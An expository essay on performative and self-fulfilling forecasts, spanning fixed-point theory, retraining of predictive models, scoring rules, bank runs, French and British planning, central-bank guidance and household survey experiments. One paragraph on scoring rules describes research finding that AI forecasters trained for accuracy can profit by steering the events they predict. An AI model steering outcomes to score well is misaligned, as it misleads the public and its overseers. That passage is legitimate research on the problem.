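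If the only problem is that forecasts move in whole steps, an approximately correct forecast is good enough. Suppose a bank publishes growth forecasts in steps of a tenth of a point, and moving the forecast by one step never changes growth by more than a tenth. The gap between outcome and forecast then changes by at most two tenths from one forecast to the next. Somewhere the gap is zero or changes from positive to negative, and at least one forecast there is within a tenth of a point of the outcome. That is accurate enough for anyone who uses growth forecasts. In an election with a million voters, a step of one vote is even smaller.

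Aubert's objection is much stronger when many people, or one powerful institution, change what they do at the same threshold. Suppose a law obliges the government to spend more whenever the official forecast shows negative growth. The economy will grow by 1% with the extra spending and shrink by 0.5% without it. Any negative forecast will therefore be followed by growth, and any forecast of zero or more by a fall in output. No published number is correct, or even close to correct, though both outcomes are easy to predict in private.

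The blog post *Fixed points and free will* offers a way out by arguing that physics seems to exclude truly discontinuous effects. Even a transistor, which engineers often treat as an on-off switch, has a resistance that varies continuously with the voltage. Likewise, a finance ministry might hesitate when a forecast is just below zero. Suppose the extra spending fades out as the forecast rises from −0.01% to 0%. R is then continuous, so the theorem holds again and there is a correct forecast of about −0.0033%. But this is of no practical help, because R is so steep there that moving the forecast by a thousandth of a percentage point would change growth by 0.15 percentage points.

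Aubert (1984), in *Karl Aubert on mathematical modelling*, complained more generally that social scientists borrow advanced mathematics for its prestige, and that citing a deep theorem is an effective way to silence a colleague. This is a little unfair to the 1954 result, since anyone can check the one-dimensional case by hand. But Aubert was right that whether R is continuous is an empirical question, which economists have to answer case by case. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, himself claimed only that "in most cases" of self-defeating forecasts at least one correct forecast exists, conceptually.

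In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found a different obstacle, which does not depend on laws or powerful institutions. The paper uses a standard model of a market economy in which people trade under uncertainty. It requires a forecast to be statistically correct, meaning that it must give the right odds, not just one correct number, when people believe it and act on it. Jordan proved that such a forecast may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

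A simple example shows how this can happen when the forecaster's data include prices. A company will have either a good year or a bad one, and a few traders know which. If the forecaster publishes the same forecast in both cases, the informed traders' orders make the share price higher before a good year. Anyone can then use the price to tell which kind of year is coming, so the forecast is incomplete. But if the forecaster reads the price and announces which kind of year is coming, the other traders change their orders too. Their orders can cancel out the effect of the informed traders' orders, so that the price is the same in both cases and the forecaster can no longer tell them apart. The jump here is in the forecaster's information, because any difference in price, however small, is enough to reveal which kind of year is coming.

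Jordan's result shows that there may be no correct forecast, though not that this is usually the case. It still limits what economists can conclude from the 1954 work. Proving that some growth figure would come true if published doesn't guarantee that a bank can publish a full set of probabilities, based on all its data, that remain correct once public.

### Retraining a model on its own effects

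Computer scientists faced the same problem when companies began using predictions to make decisions about large numbers of people. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that predicts which customers will fail to repay a loan. If the bank charges risky customers more interest, they become more likely to default. Customers may also change how they pay their bills to look safer. Either way, the bank's new data differ from the data it used to build the model.

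The usual remedy is retraining. The bank refits its model to the new data, uses it for a while, collects more data and repeats the process. This is the same method as republishing the last outcome, with a whole model in place of a single number. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and three colleagues proved a theorem about when retraining works. Two of those colleagues, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, restate it in their survey.

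The theorem uses three numbers. The sensitivity ε measures how far the data can shift when the bank changes its model by one unit. The number γ measures how sharply the model's error curves upwards around its best settings, so a large γ means that the data point clearly to one best model. The number β measures how strongly a shift in the data can change the direction in which the bank should adjust the model. Retraining converges to a single model if

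ε < γ / β

People's reactions must be weak compared with how firmly the data determine the best model. After k rounds of retraining, the distance to the final model is at most (εβ/γ)^k times the starting distance. If εβ/γ is one half, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of what it was.

The two imaginary economies fit this theorem. If the model is a single number f and the error is half the squared difference between f and the outcome, then γ and β are both 1, and ε is the size of the slope b. The condition then requires b to be between −1 and 1. It holds for the economy with the expanding firms, where b is 0.5, and fails for the one with the nervous government, where b is −1.5.

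Unlike the 1954 papers, this theorem gives a procedure for reaching the fixed point, and the bank doesn't need to know how customers will react. The bank's model can be crude, and doesn't have to predict defaults perfectly even when its predictions are private. Retraining will lead to the version of that model that fits best once customers have reacted to it.

Such a model is called performatively stable. To write this down, let θ stand for the model's settings, D(θ) for the data that appear when the bank uses those settings, and Risk(θ, D) for the average error of model θ on data D. A model θ_S is performatively stable if no other model has a smaller error on the data that θ_S itself produces:

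Risk(θ_S, D(θ_S)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ_S)) for every θ

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because the bank never sees data that challenge it. Another model might do much better if the bank used it, since customers would then behave differently. A model θ_O is performatively optimal if it has the smallest error when the bank judges every model on the data that the model itself would produce:

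Risk(θ_O, D(θ_O)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ)) for every θ

As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, the bank can check whether a model is stable by using only that model, collecting the data and seeing whether any other model fits the data better. To check whether a model is optimal, it would have to know how customers would respond to every other model. An optimal model also need not be stable. Its error may be low partly because of what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering, pushing people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. For example, a bank could predict defaults very accurately by charging some customers so much interest that nearly all of them default.

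### Calibrated and useless

The retraining theorem still requires smooth reactions, so it doesn't cover the law that triggers government spending. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that a forecaster who may choose forecasts partly at random can always be at least approximately calibrated, even if people's reactions jump. The only requirement is that outcomes stay within a bounded range.

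Perdomo's version of calibration uses a list of tests. Each test gives a weight c to every case, depending on its circumstances x and on the published forecast p. The forecaster passes if the average of

c(x, p) × (y − p)

is close to zero for every test on the list. If the only test gives every case a weight of 1, the forecaster just has to get the average right. Other tests can look for errors among young borrowers, or among cases with high forecasts. A forecaster who passes them all has left no error that anyone using those tests could detect.

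One of Perdomo's forecasting methods uses past errors to choose the next probability, p. For each possible value of p, a program adds up its past errors (outcome minus forecast), giving more weight to cases in which the circumstances were similar to the present ones and the forecast was close to p. A positive sum means that its forecasts in those cases were, on balance, too low. If the sum is positive or zero at p = 1, the program publishes 1. If the sum is negative or zero at p = 0, it publishes 0. Otherwise the sum changes sign somewhere in between, and the program publishes the value of p at which the sum is zero.

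That last step relies on the same fact as the 1954 proof, that a continuous quantity cannot change sign without passing through zero. But here only the weights have to be continuous, and the programmer chooses those, so the public can react abruptly. After n rounds, the program has used n different rules for turning circumstances into forecasts. From then on, it picks one of these rules at random for each new case. Perdomo proves that these forecasts also pass the tests, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many rounds.

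This answers Morgenstern more fully than the 1954 theorem did, because it includes a way to find the forecasts and allows for jumps. Perdomo then shows how little it may be worth. In his example, an event either happens or doesn't, and its probability depends on the published forecast p:

g(p) = p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5

g(p) = p − 0.01 if p is above 0.5

No single number is correct. If the forecaster publishes 50%, the event has a 51% chance, and if the forecaster publishes 51%, it has a 50% chance. The forecaster can instead toss a coin each time and publish either 50% or a number just above it, such as 50.01%. The event then happens in 51% of the cases with the lower forecast and 49.01% of the cases with the higher one, so the average forecast and the average outcome are both 50.005%. A test could detect the errors only by treating 50% and 50.01% very differently. As the forecaster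 moves the two numbers closer together, the error measured by any test that varies continuously with the forecast shrinks to zero.

These forecasts are all about 50%, even though they look excellent. Statisticians often score a forecast p by its squared error, (y − p)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. When p is near one half, the error is about one quarter whether or not the event happens. If the forecaster had always published 0, the event would have happened only 1% of the time, and the average squared error would have been 0.01. Always publishing 1 would also have given 0.01. The calibrated forecasts have an error 25 times as large, and Perdomo shows that hardly any forecast could do worse in this example.

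Forecasts near 50% are stable because 50% is the best guess given the data they produce. A forecast of 0 is optimal but not stable. The event then happens 1% of the time, so anyone who saw the data would want to raise the forecast to 1%. Perdomo proves that for yes-or-no outcomes, passing the right tests always leads to stability in this sense. A forecaster who corrects every visible error may therefore settle on a forecast close to the worst one available.

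The public in this example obeys the forecast almost completely, which is arguably contrived. When reactions are that strong, a good calibration record is no evidence that the forecaster knows anything about the event. Squared error also gives the forecaster no basis for choosing between publishing 0 and 1, though the public will care a great deal about that choice if the event is a recession.

### One economy and one forecast at a time

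A bank that assesses 20,000 loan applications a month gets 20,000 outcomes for each month's forecasts, while a central bank gets one outcome a quarter. By Perdomo's formula, a forecaster needs about 4,800 cases to be 95% sure that its average error is below ten percentage points, even if it runs only a single test and ignores one of the formula's two sources of error. A central bank making four forecasts a year would need about 1,200 years to collect that many.

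The formula covers the worst case, so far fewer forecasts might be needed in practice. If quarters were independent, 100 of them would be enough to compare the average forecast with the average outcome to within about ten percentage points. But a recession usually lasts several quarters, so they are not independent. And in an economy that ignored forecasts, a central bank could pass this single test with useless forecasts, by publishing the long-run frequency of recessions every quarter.

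Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that in machine learning, separate predictions about individuals are usually what change behaviour, whereas in macroeconomics one central forecast affects the whole economy. A lender can test how people react to its predictions by showing different risk scores to similar customers and comparing what they do. A central bank has no such test because it cannot give each half of the country a different forecast. Even if it could, the two halves would still trade with each other, so each forecast would affect both.

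Random forecasts make much less sense for a single economy. Suppose the government gives businesses emergency support whenever the central bank puts the chance of a recession above 50%. The chance is 80% without support and 20% with it, so no published probability is correct. The bank therefore follows Perdomo's method and tosses a coin to choose between publishing 50% and 50.01%. If thousands of similar countries did this, about half would have recessions, so the forecasts would be calibrated. In a single country, the coin toss decides whether businesses get support. After the toss, the bank's staff know whether the real chance is 80% or 20%, but they publish a figure of about 50%.

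In theory, retraining needs fewer rounds than this. In the economy with the expanding firms, a forecaster who starts at 3 is within 0.1 of the correct forecast after four rounds, which is one year of quarterly forecasts. But growth in a real economy also depends on strikes, oil prices and much else. If these typically move growth by two points, one round of retraining would take about 64 quarters, or sixteen years, because the forecaster would have to publish the same forecast for that long to estimate the average outcome to within a quarter of a point.

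The basic theory of retraining also assumes that people respond to each model as if they had never seen an earlier one, which is unlikely to hold for sixteen years. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that an institution that understands people's response well enough to simulate it can retrain its model inside the simulation, without waiting for real responses. A central bank would then need a good model of its readers instead of thousands of trials.

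How good that model must be depends on how strongly people react. Suppose people expect growth of e, growth would be y₀ if the bank published nothing, and publishing a forecast f changes growth by b × (f − e). If the bank publishes its correct private forecast, y₀, people's reaction makes growth differ from the forecast by b × (y₀ − e). If the forecast is two points below what people expected and b is 0.1, the error is 0.2 points, a tenth of the typical error in forecasting growth a year or two ahead. If b is 0.9, the error is 1.8 points, which is too large for the bank to ignore.

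## If several forecasts would come true, which one should be published?

Forecasts that would each come true if published can describe very different futures. Bank runs are the clearest case, because a bank lends out its depositors' money for years while promising to repay any of them on demand. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) presents a small model of this arrangement.

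Suppose 100 depositors each put $1,000 into a bank, which lends all of it. Every $1,000 of loans brings in $1,500 if the bank waits until the loans fall due, but only $1,000 if it calls them in early. The bank promises $1,250 to anyone who withdraws early and divides whatever is left at the end among those who wait. Ten depositors will need cash early whatever happens. The other 90 can either withdraw early or wait, and will choose whichever pays more.

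If only the ten withdraw, the bank pays out $12,500. The remaining $87,500 in loans grows to $131,250, or about $1,458 for each of the 90 others, so they are right to wait. If 40 people withdraw, those who wait get $1,250, the same as those who withdrew. If more than 40 withdraw, those who wait get less. If all 100 try to withdraw, the bank runs out of money after paying 80, and the last 20 get nothing.

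Suppose someone publishes a forecast of the number of withdrawals, and every depositor believes it. If the forecast is below 40, ten people withdraw. If it is 40 or more, all 100 do. Forecasts of 10 and 100 would therefore both come true. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer either, but the choice determines whether the bank survives with 10 withdrawals or fails with 100.

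Merton's depositors believed a false rumour that their bank was insolvent. A forecast of 100 withdrawals, by contrast, contains no false statement about the bank's loans and turns out to be exactly right. In Diamond and Dybvig's model, almost anything that makes depositors expect a run can start one, including a bad earnings report, sunspots or "a negative government forecast".

In this example, the forecast of no run is clearly the one to publish. Depositors get $1,000 on average in a run, and at least $1,250 each without one. The bank can also make the forecast of a run false. If it announces that it will stop paying after 30 early withdrawals, those who wait can count on at least $1,339, so they have no reason to rush, and ten people withdraw whatever the forecast. But if 35 people need cash, five of them cannot get it. Deposit insurance avoids this problem because the government promises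 to cover everyone. If depositors believe the promise, there is no run and the government never has to pay, though Diamond and Dybvig note that insurance may affect how much risk bank managers take with their loans.

No government can insure every factory owner against a lack of customers, so in most of the economy there may still be more than one forecast that would come true if published.

### Paying forecasters to be accurate

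A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts of events that the forecaster cannot influence. It gives the best expected score to a forecaster who reports the probability he or she believes. Squared error is one such rule. If someone thinks an event has a 30% chance, announcing 30% gives an expected squared error of 0.21, and announcing anything else gives a larger one. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most work on scoring rules assumes that the forecast does not affect the event, an assumption John McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956.

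Without that assumption, a wrong forecast can earn a higher reward than a correct one. Suppose that after a newspaper publishes the probability p of a bank run, the true chance of a run is 0.1 + 0.8p. The only correct forecast is 50%, since 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5, and its expected squared error is 0.25. If the newspaper publishes 0% instead, there is a run 10% of the time and the expected squared error is only 0.10. A forecast of 100% is also wrong and has the same expected error. The correct forecast has the worst expected score of all, because the expected squared error is 0.1 + 0.6p − 0.6p², which is largest at p = 0.5.

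This is another case of steering, like the lender that makes defaults predictable by charging so much interest that nearly everyone defaults.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that this problem affects every scoring rule that strictly rewards honesty when forecasts don't affect outcomes. For each such rule, there are situations where exactly one forecast is correct but a different one scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how people react, the best-scoring forecast is almost never correct if it is strictly between 0 and 100%.

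The error is smaller when the forecaster has less influence. If a forecast of p makes the true chance 0.24 + 0.2p, the correct forecast is 30%, but the best expected score goes to a forecast of about 23%, after which the event has a 29% chance. The forecaster gains very little, because the expected squared error falls only from 0.210 to 0.207. A person would need to know the public's reactions very precisely to exploit such a small difference, and most economists' pay does not depend on squared error. Oesterheld and colleagues were mainly concerned with AI forecasters, which developers can train to maximise this kind of score. In their simulations, forecasts were often wrong by more than 5 to 10 percentage points. However, they generated the public's reactions at random, so these figures are weak evidence of how wrong forecasts of a real economy would be.

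In their bank-run example, a forecast that a run has a 10%, 60% or 90% chance would prove correct if published. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected squared error, 0.09, though the bank will probably survive after the first and fail after the second. Under their formula for how depositors react, a forecast of 100% scores best. A run then follows 94.6% of the time and the expected squared error is 0.054, so a prize for accuracy would reward the newspaper for announcing that a run was certain.

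A better-designed scoring rule helps only a little. When there are two possible outcomes and a known limit on how strongly people react, Oesterheld and colleagues can design a rule that brings the best-scoring forecast as close to a correct one as they like. But the rule has to reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. A human forecaster might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. If several forecasts are correct, the rule also favours either the highest or the lowest of them, so the rule's designer is choosing the outcome. With three or more outcomes, such as recession, slow growth and boom, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no rule can get arbitrarily close for every possible reaction. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had earlier found a simple class of rules that removes the incentive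 to manipulate, but for a particular model with two outcomes and audits of the forecaster.

Another remedy is to build a forecaster that ignores its own influence. Treutlein and Hudson describe one in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. It treats the current chance of the event as given and only tries to match it. In effect, each new forecast is the chance that resulted from the last one, so if the forecaster settles, it settles on a correct forecast. In the example with three correct forecasts, a newspaper using this method would end up at 10% if it started below 60%, and at 90% if it started above. Either forecast would be correct, but the bank's fate would depend on the newspaper's first guess.

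### A shared forecast for French industry

French governments after the Second World War tried to choose deliberately which forecast to publish. In January 1946 they set up the General Planning Commissariat under Jean Monnet. Its method, which became known as indicative planning, was to publish a projection for the whole economy and for each industry, and to leave firms mostly free to ignore it.

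The idea behind it resembles the bank run, except that shared expectations produce growth instead of collapse. A steel company will build a new mill if it expects car makers to expand, and car makers will expand if they expect enough steel and enough customers with rising wages. The economy may grow by 3% if every firm prepares for 3%, and by 5% if every firm prepares for 5%. Pierre Massé, who ran the office from 1959, called the plan an "uncertainty reducer". According to *Uncertainty and Planning* (Caldari, 2024), he argued that firms can learn little from today's prices about goods they will sell many years from now, and that if each firm makes its own guess, their plans may contradict one another.

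Kindleberger's *French Planning* (1967) describes how the planning office made its projections. The office and the Treasury started from a few possible growth rates, such as 3, 4.5 and 6% a year, and the government chose one. Committees of employers, trade unionists, officials and experts worked out what that rate would mean for steel, farming, housing and so on. The staff then passed the figures back and forth until the output each industry planned matched what the others planned to buy, in effect searching for a fixed point by hand. This took at least three years. The office had only about 35 professionals, but some 3,000 people served on the committees and working parties for the Fourth Plan, which covered 1962 to 1965.

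Kindleberger thought the meetings mattered more than the calculations. He saw a faint resemblance to "a revivalist prayer meeting", because managers came away believing that expansion was inevitable.

France did grow quickly, but it is hard to tell how much the projections contributed, because the government could also lend money. Public funds and bank credit paid for 61% of the steel industry's investment under the First Plan. A steel company that followed the projection may have believed it, or may have wanted the loan. By the Third Plan, which began in 1958, the share had fallen to 11%, so the government had much less influence over the industry.

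The projections were often wrong. Under the Second Plan, firms reached four-year targets in two years. The Third Plan called for growth of 5% a year, but growth dropped to about 1% when the government tightened its budget and devalued the franc, and the planners had to revise their figures. Inflation in 1963 forced the government to abandon many of the Fourth Plan's objectives. If firms had done whatever the plan predicted, these misses would not have happened.

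Economists have reached different conclusions about how well indicative planning worked. Estrin and Holmes's *French Planning and Industrial Policy* (1983) concludes that planning contributed a great deal to French industrial policy and performance until the mid-1960s and much less afterwards, for both economic and political reasons. Murrell's *Planning and Coordination of Economic Policy in Market Economies* finds that planning was far from successful in coordinating economic policy in France, Japan, the Netherlands and Sweden. These two findings are compatible, because a plan can influence companies' decisions without influencing the government's economic policy. Balassa's *Indicative planning in developing countries* finds no favourable economic effects in poorer countries.

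In *Result-Oriented and Process-Oriented Evaluations of Indicative Planning*, part of a later exchange with Estrin and Holmes, Murrell (1990) objected to judging planning by its results because the necessary information is bound to be missing. Kindleberger gives a reason that follows from the bank example. Any plan tends to confirm itself, so a country that hits its targets has not shown that they were the best ones or that it needed a plan.

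A shared forecast can also coordinate firms badly. In 1960 the Japanese government announced a ten-year plan to double industrial capacity. According to Kindleberger, each aggressive competitor responded by doubling its own capacity in a single year, and serious inflation followed. In France, by contrast, the economist Vera Lutz worried that firms would not share a forecast in the first place. As Caldari recounts, she argued that competing firms will not naturally arrive at compatible forecasts, and that an industry can share one view of the future only if it acts as a single firm, which in practice means a cartel.

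### Britain chooses 25%

Britain copied the method in 1965 with a National Plan that called for output to rise by 25% between 1964 and 1970, or 3.8% a year. The summary in the National Archives' *The National Plan* (1965) told industry it would "need to step up its plans for buying more plant and equipment".

In *The Plan that failed* (Brunner, 1967), the economist John Brunner, a former Treasury official and a hostile critic, guessed at where the figure came from. He suggested that the previous government had discredited a target of 4% a year and that 3.5% was too dull to inspire anyone, so the planners chose a six-year period, over which a slightly optimistic annual rate adds up to an impressive 25%.

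Brunner's criticism of the survey behind the Plan does not depend on that guess. In early 1965 the government asked almost every sizeable firm to forecast its output, investment and employment up to 1970. The questionnaire told firms to assume that national output would grow by a quarter, so their answers could not show whether it would. Brunner also pointed out that no firm likes to tell its rivals that it expects to lose customers. If no firm predicts a smaller share of the market and some predict a larger one, the forecasts add up to more than the whole market.

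Growth soon fell behind the Plan. In a confidential letter to the prime minister early in July 1966, George Brown, the minister in charge, proposed to admit publicly that the country was now less likely to reach all its targets on time (Brown 1966, *Failure of National Plan*). But he would not publish a lower growth figure, because that would raise "problems of confidence in industry". He evidently feared that a lower forecast would be self-fulfilling. A few weeks earlier, he had told industrialists to keep aiming at the Plan's objectives, according to *national plan review* in Hansard, the official record of Parliament.

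Two weeks after the letter, the government raised taxes, cut spending and froze wages to protect the pound. According to official figures in Hansard (1968), growth averaged 1.8% a year from 1965 to 1967, compared with 3.6% in the three years before and the Plan's 3.8%.

The Plan treated 3.8% as a forecast that would come true if firms believed it. But when British output grew fast, imports grew too, and the country ran short of the foreign currency it needed to hold the pound at its fixed exchange rate. The government then slowed the economy down, so it would probably have prevented 3.8% growth even if every firm had believed the forecast. A planner choosing among forecasts that would come true cannot add another just by announcing it.

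### Forecasts and promises

Central banks now steer expectations by telling the public what they are likely to do with interest rates, a practice called forward guidance. It became important after 2008, when several central banks had cut rates almost to zero and could not go much lower. A firm deciding whether to borrow for ten years cares about future rates as well as today's, so a central bank can encourage borrowing by persuading people that rates will stay low.

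In August 2011 the Federal Reserve announced that economic conditions were likely to warrant exceptionally low interest rates at least until mid-2013. A business owner could read this as a forecast of two more bad years and put off expanding. Or the owner could read it as a promise to keep credit cheap even if the economy recovered sooner, and decide to expand. The announcement could therefore lower investment or raise it. In a 2012 paper, Jeffrey Campbell and three colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago called such forecasts Delphic, after the Greek oracle, and such promises Odyssean, after Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast so he could not steer towards the Sirens.

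The comparison with Odysseus fits because the central bank will later be tempted to break its word. Promising to keep rates low after a recovery helps the economy now, because people who expect low rates spend more. But once the recovery arrives, that spending has already happened, and the bank would rather raise rates to hold down inflation. If people foresee this, they won't believe the promise. In September 2012 the Fed moved closer to a promise by saying that it expected to keep supporting the economy for a considerable time after the recovery had strengthened.

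A central bank sets its own interest rate, so it can make almost any forecast of that rate come true. An accurate forecast mainly shows that the bank did what it said it would, and is little evidence of how well it understands the economy. The accompanying forecasts of growth and inflation are better evidence, because the bank can only influence those outcomes.

The Bank of England combined a promise with a forecast in August 2013. It promised not to raise its rate from 0.5% at least until unemployment had fallen to 7%, unless inflation or financial risks rose too far, and it forecast that unemployment would take about three years to fall that far. Unemployment fell below 7% in less than a year. The Bank kept its promise and did not raise the rate until 2017, but its forecast was badly wrong. Anyone who had taken the forecast as part of the promise would have expected unemployment to fall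 much more slowly than it did.

### When everyone follows the same forecast

The planners and central banks in these examples wanted people to rely on a common forecast. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, showed that relying on one can make everyone's decisions worse. In their model, each firm has some private information about the economy, perhaps from its order book, and also sees a public forecast. It wants its actions to suit the economy and to stay close to what other firms do. A shop, for example, wants a price that matches demand but is not far from its competitors' prices.

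Because every firm sees the public forecast, it is a good guide to what the others will do, even when it is a poor guide to the economy. Firms therefore give it more weight than its accuracy deserves. Let r be the importance of matching other firms, from 0 to 1. Let α be the precision of the public forecast and β the precision of a firm's own information, where precision is 1 divided by the typical error squared. A firm that cared only about the economy would give the public forecast a weight of α / (α + β). In the model it gives

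α / (α + β(1 − r))

which is larger whenever r is above zero. The table shows what happens if r is 0.75 and each firm's own information has a typical error of one percentage point. The last column is the average squared distance between what firms do and what would suit the economy.

| Typical error of public forecast | Weight it deserves | Weight firms give it | Resulting squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
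| No public forecast | – | – | 1.00 |
| 3 points | 10% | 31% | 1.33 |
| 2 points | 20% | 50% | 1.25 |
| 1 point | 50% | 80% | 0.68 |

A public forecast that is typically off by two or three points does harm, because firms neglect their own information and all make the same mistake. A forecast as accurate as that information helps a good deal.

Lars Svensson (2006), in a comment on the paper in the *American Economic Review*, accepted the mathematics and argued that it supports publication. In the model, making a public forecast more accurate can do harm only if

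α / β < (2r − 1)(1 − r)

The right-hand side peaks at one eighth, when r is 0.75. The public forecast's typical error would therefore have to be at least 2.8 times that of a single firm's own information. Svensson also showed that if the public forecast is at least as accurate as private information, publishing it is always better than publishing nothing. It is hard to believe that a central bank with hundreds of economists knows so much less about national growth than one shopkeeper does, but a firm could easily know more than the bank about local demand or its own industry.

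Morris and Shin's result also depends on the assumption that society gains nothing when firms match one another, because one shop's gain from being close to the average is another's loss. That may be reasonable for speculators guessing what other speculators will pay, but it does not fit steel mills and car factories, which produce more when they expand together. George-Marios Angeletos and Alessandro Pavan (2004) studied investment in which firms benefit from expanding together, and found that more precise public information makes people better off when there is only one possible outcome. When there are several, it helps firms coordinate more closely on whichever one they expect, whether good or bad.

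Publishing a forecast can also make it harder for a central bank to learn about the economy, which it does partly from the prices that firms and traders set. Morris and Shin argued in a 2005 paper that if firms and traders rely heavily on the bank's forecast, their prices reflect less of what they know themselves. The bank may then mistake the influence of its own forecast on prices for confirmation that the forecast was right.

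### Who has the authority to choose?

Publishing a forecast is a technical job if only one would come true, but if several would, somebody has to choose which outcome people should prepare for. Skill in economics doesn't give anyone the right to make that choice. A hedge fund that had bet against the bank in the opening example could publish a forecast of 100 withdrawals, be exactly right and make a lot of money.

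Central banks have a partial answer, because elected governments usually give them a mandate. The British government sets an inflation target of 2%, and the Bank of England chooses interest rates to meet it. If one believable forecast would lead to 2% inflation and another to 6%, the Bank should publish the first. The mandate is much less useful for choosing between two forecasts that would both lead to 2% inflation if one would also raise house prices, which benefits owners and hurts first-time buyers.

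French planners slowly gave the choice to elected politicians. According to Kindleberger, the government adopted the First and Third Plans by administrative order. For the Fourth, a council of employers, unions and other interest groups persuaded the planners to raise the growth rate from 5 to 5.5%, and Parliament debated the plan only when it was nearly finished. The government sent the Fifth Plan to Parliament earlier, while members could still change its main choices. Brunner wanted the same openness in Britain. He accepted that a government may decide to favour investment over consumption, but thought honesty required it to present the resulting figures as "the political judgements they are".

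Staying silent does not avoid the choice, since depositors who hear nothing from the authorities will act on the next rumour. Publishing both correct forecasts does not avoid it either, because a notice that either 10 or 100 people will withdraw their money tomorrow would send most readers to the bank. The French parliament could spend months discussing growth rates because firms take years to build factories. But depositors can empty a bank in a day, so a legislature that wants to prevent a run has to choose before anyone makes a forecast, by passing a deposit insurance law.

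## How much do households and firms react to published forecasts?

A depositor who believes a forecast of a bank run has an obvious reason to act on it, but a family that reads a forecast of 1% growth may have no reason to do anything. Economists have run experiments to measure how people react, showing some people a real forecast and comparing them with others who saw a different forecast or none.

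The results help estimate the slope of the response function R, the number b in the earlier examples. A forecast can affect growth only if it reaches people, changes what they expect and then changes what they spend.

### A 5% or a 35% chance of recession

In the summer of 2017, Roth and Wohlfart surveyed 1,124 Americans with full-time jobs for *How Do Expectations About the Macroeconomy Affect Personal Expectations and Behavior?* (2019). The median respondent put the chance that US output would fall in the last quarter of the year at 40%, while the median professional forecaster put it at 15%. Each respondent then saw one of two real forecasts from a survey of professionals, chosen at random: the most pessimistic, a 35% chance, or one of the most optimistic, a 5% chance.

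About ten minutes later, respondents estimated the chance of a recession again. On average, they had moved a third of the way from their first answer to the forecast they saw, so the two groups ended up about 10 percentage points apart. People who came to think a recession was 10 points more likely also rated their own risk of unemployment about one point higher. They planned to spend less on food and leisure over the next four weeks, though the change was small compared with the usual differences between people's plans.

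It is less clear whether they carried out these plans. Roth and Wohlfart questioned 737 of the same people two weeks later and found no reliable difference in what they had spent. The clearest difference was in the stock market, where 54 people who had seen the optimistic forecast reported buying more shares than they sold, against 41 who had seen the pessimistic one. These numbers are small and self-reported. By then, only about 40% of the original change in beliefs about a recession remained.

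### Growth forecasts and confidence

In September 2020, Coibion, Georgarakos and colleagues ran a larger experiment with about 10,000 households in six euro-area countries, reported in *The Effect of Macroeconomic Uncertainty on Household Spending* (2024). They told one group that professional forecasters expected the euro area to grow by 5.6% in 2021, and another that the highest and lowest forecasts were 4.8 percentage points apart. They told a third group both facts and a control group neither.

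Anyone could have looked up these figures, yet households that saw the professional forecast almost replaced their earlier views with it. They had typically expected growth of about 1.5%, and they disagreed widely. If two households' first forecasts were ten points apart, their second forecasts would still be about 7.6 points apart in the control group, but only one point apart if both had seen the 5.6% figure. If households had rational expectations, as most DSGE models assume, they would already have taken the figures into account and the messages would have changed nothing.

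The survey later asked households what they had spent. Those who became one point more optimistic about growth, but no more or less certain, spent about 0.8% less in the following month. The managers in the opening example did the opposite. The true effect on households could be anything from a cut of 1.7% to roughly zero. Four months after the experiment, the estimate was about half as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The paper's text describes the effect as very small, about 0.1% for a six-point rise in expected growth, but the coefficient in its results implies a cut of nearly 5%. Both the sign and the size of the effect are therefore in doubt.

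Uncertainty had a stronger effect. The economists measured it as the standard deviation of a household's guesses about growth. When this rose by one point, spending fell by about 3.4% in the next month and by almost as much four months later. These estimates are imprecise too, but a simple comparison supports them. Households that learned only how much the professionals disagreed hardly changed their growth forecasts. But most had been even less certain than the professionals, so learning this made them less uncertain. Those that had started with extreme forecasts, and had usually been the least certain, then spent more than similar households in the control group. The increase was about as large as among households that saw the growth figure.

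A forecast may therefore raise household spending whether its number is high or low, as long as it makes readers more certain. The messages raised spending by an estimated 0.5 to 0.8% on average. This shifts the whole line R upwards without making it steeper, so a forecaster could allow for it by adding roughly the same small amount to every forecast. The amount would depend on how uncertain people were beforehand, and they were very uncertain in September 2020, during the pandemic.

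### Readers have their own theories

People may believe a forecast and still react in ways the forecaster's model would not predict. *Monetary Policy Communications and Their Effects on Household Inflation Expectations* (Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber, 2022) describes a 2018 experiment in which nearly 20,000 Americans were given one of eight messages or no message. People who read that the Federal Reserve forecast inflation of 1.9% lowered their own forecasts by 1.1 percentage points more than people who read nothing. Reading the Fed's full statement after a meeting, in its dense official language, had about the same effect. A *USA Today* article about the same meeting had less than half the effect.

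A small part of this reaction may come from having just seen a low number. People who read that the US population had grown by 2% in three years also lowered their inflation forecasts by 0.2 percentage points.

Most of these people were in a programme where households scan their shopping to record what they buy. When someone's inflation forecast fell by one point, their recorded spending fell by about 0.9% over the following months, perhaps because they had less reason to buy before prices rose. But they also became about 1.5 percentage points more likely to buy a car, an appliance or another expensive item. A forecast of low inflation can therefore reduce supermarket sales while increasing car sales.

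Another group learned that unemployment was about 4%. The average guess had been 6.3%, so this was good news for most people, and they lowered their inflation forecasts by 0.3 percentage points. In many central bank models, low unemployment instead pushes wages and prices up. A central bank that used such a model to predict how people would react to its unemployment forecast could get the direction wrong.

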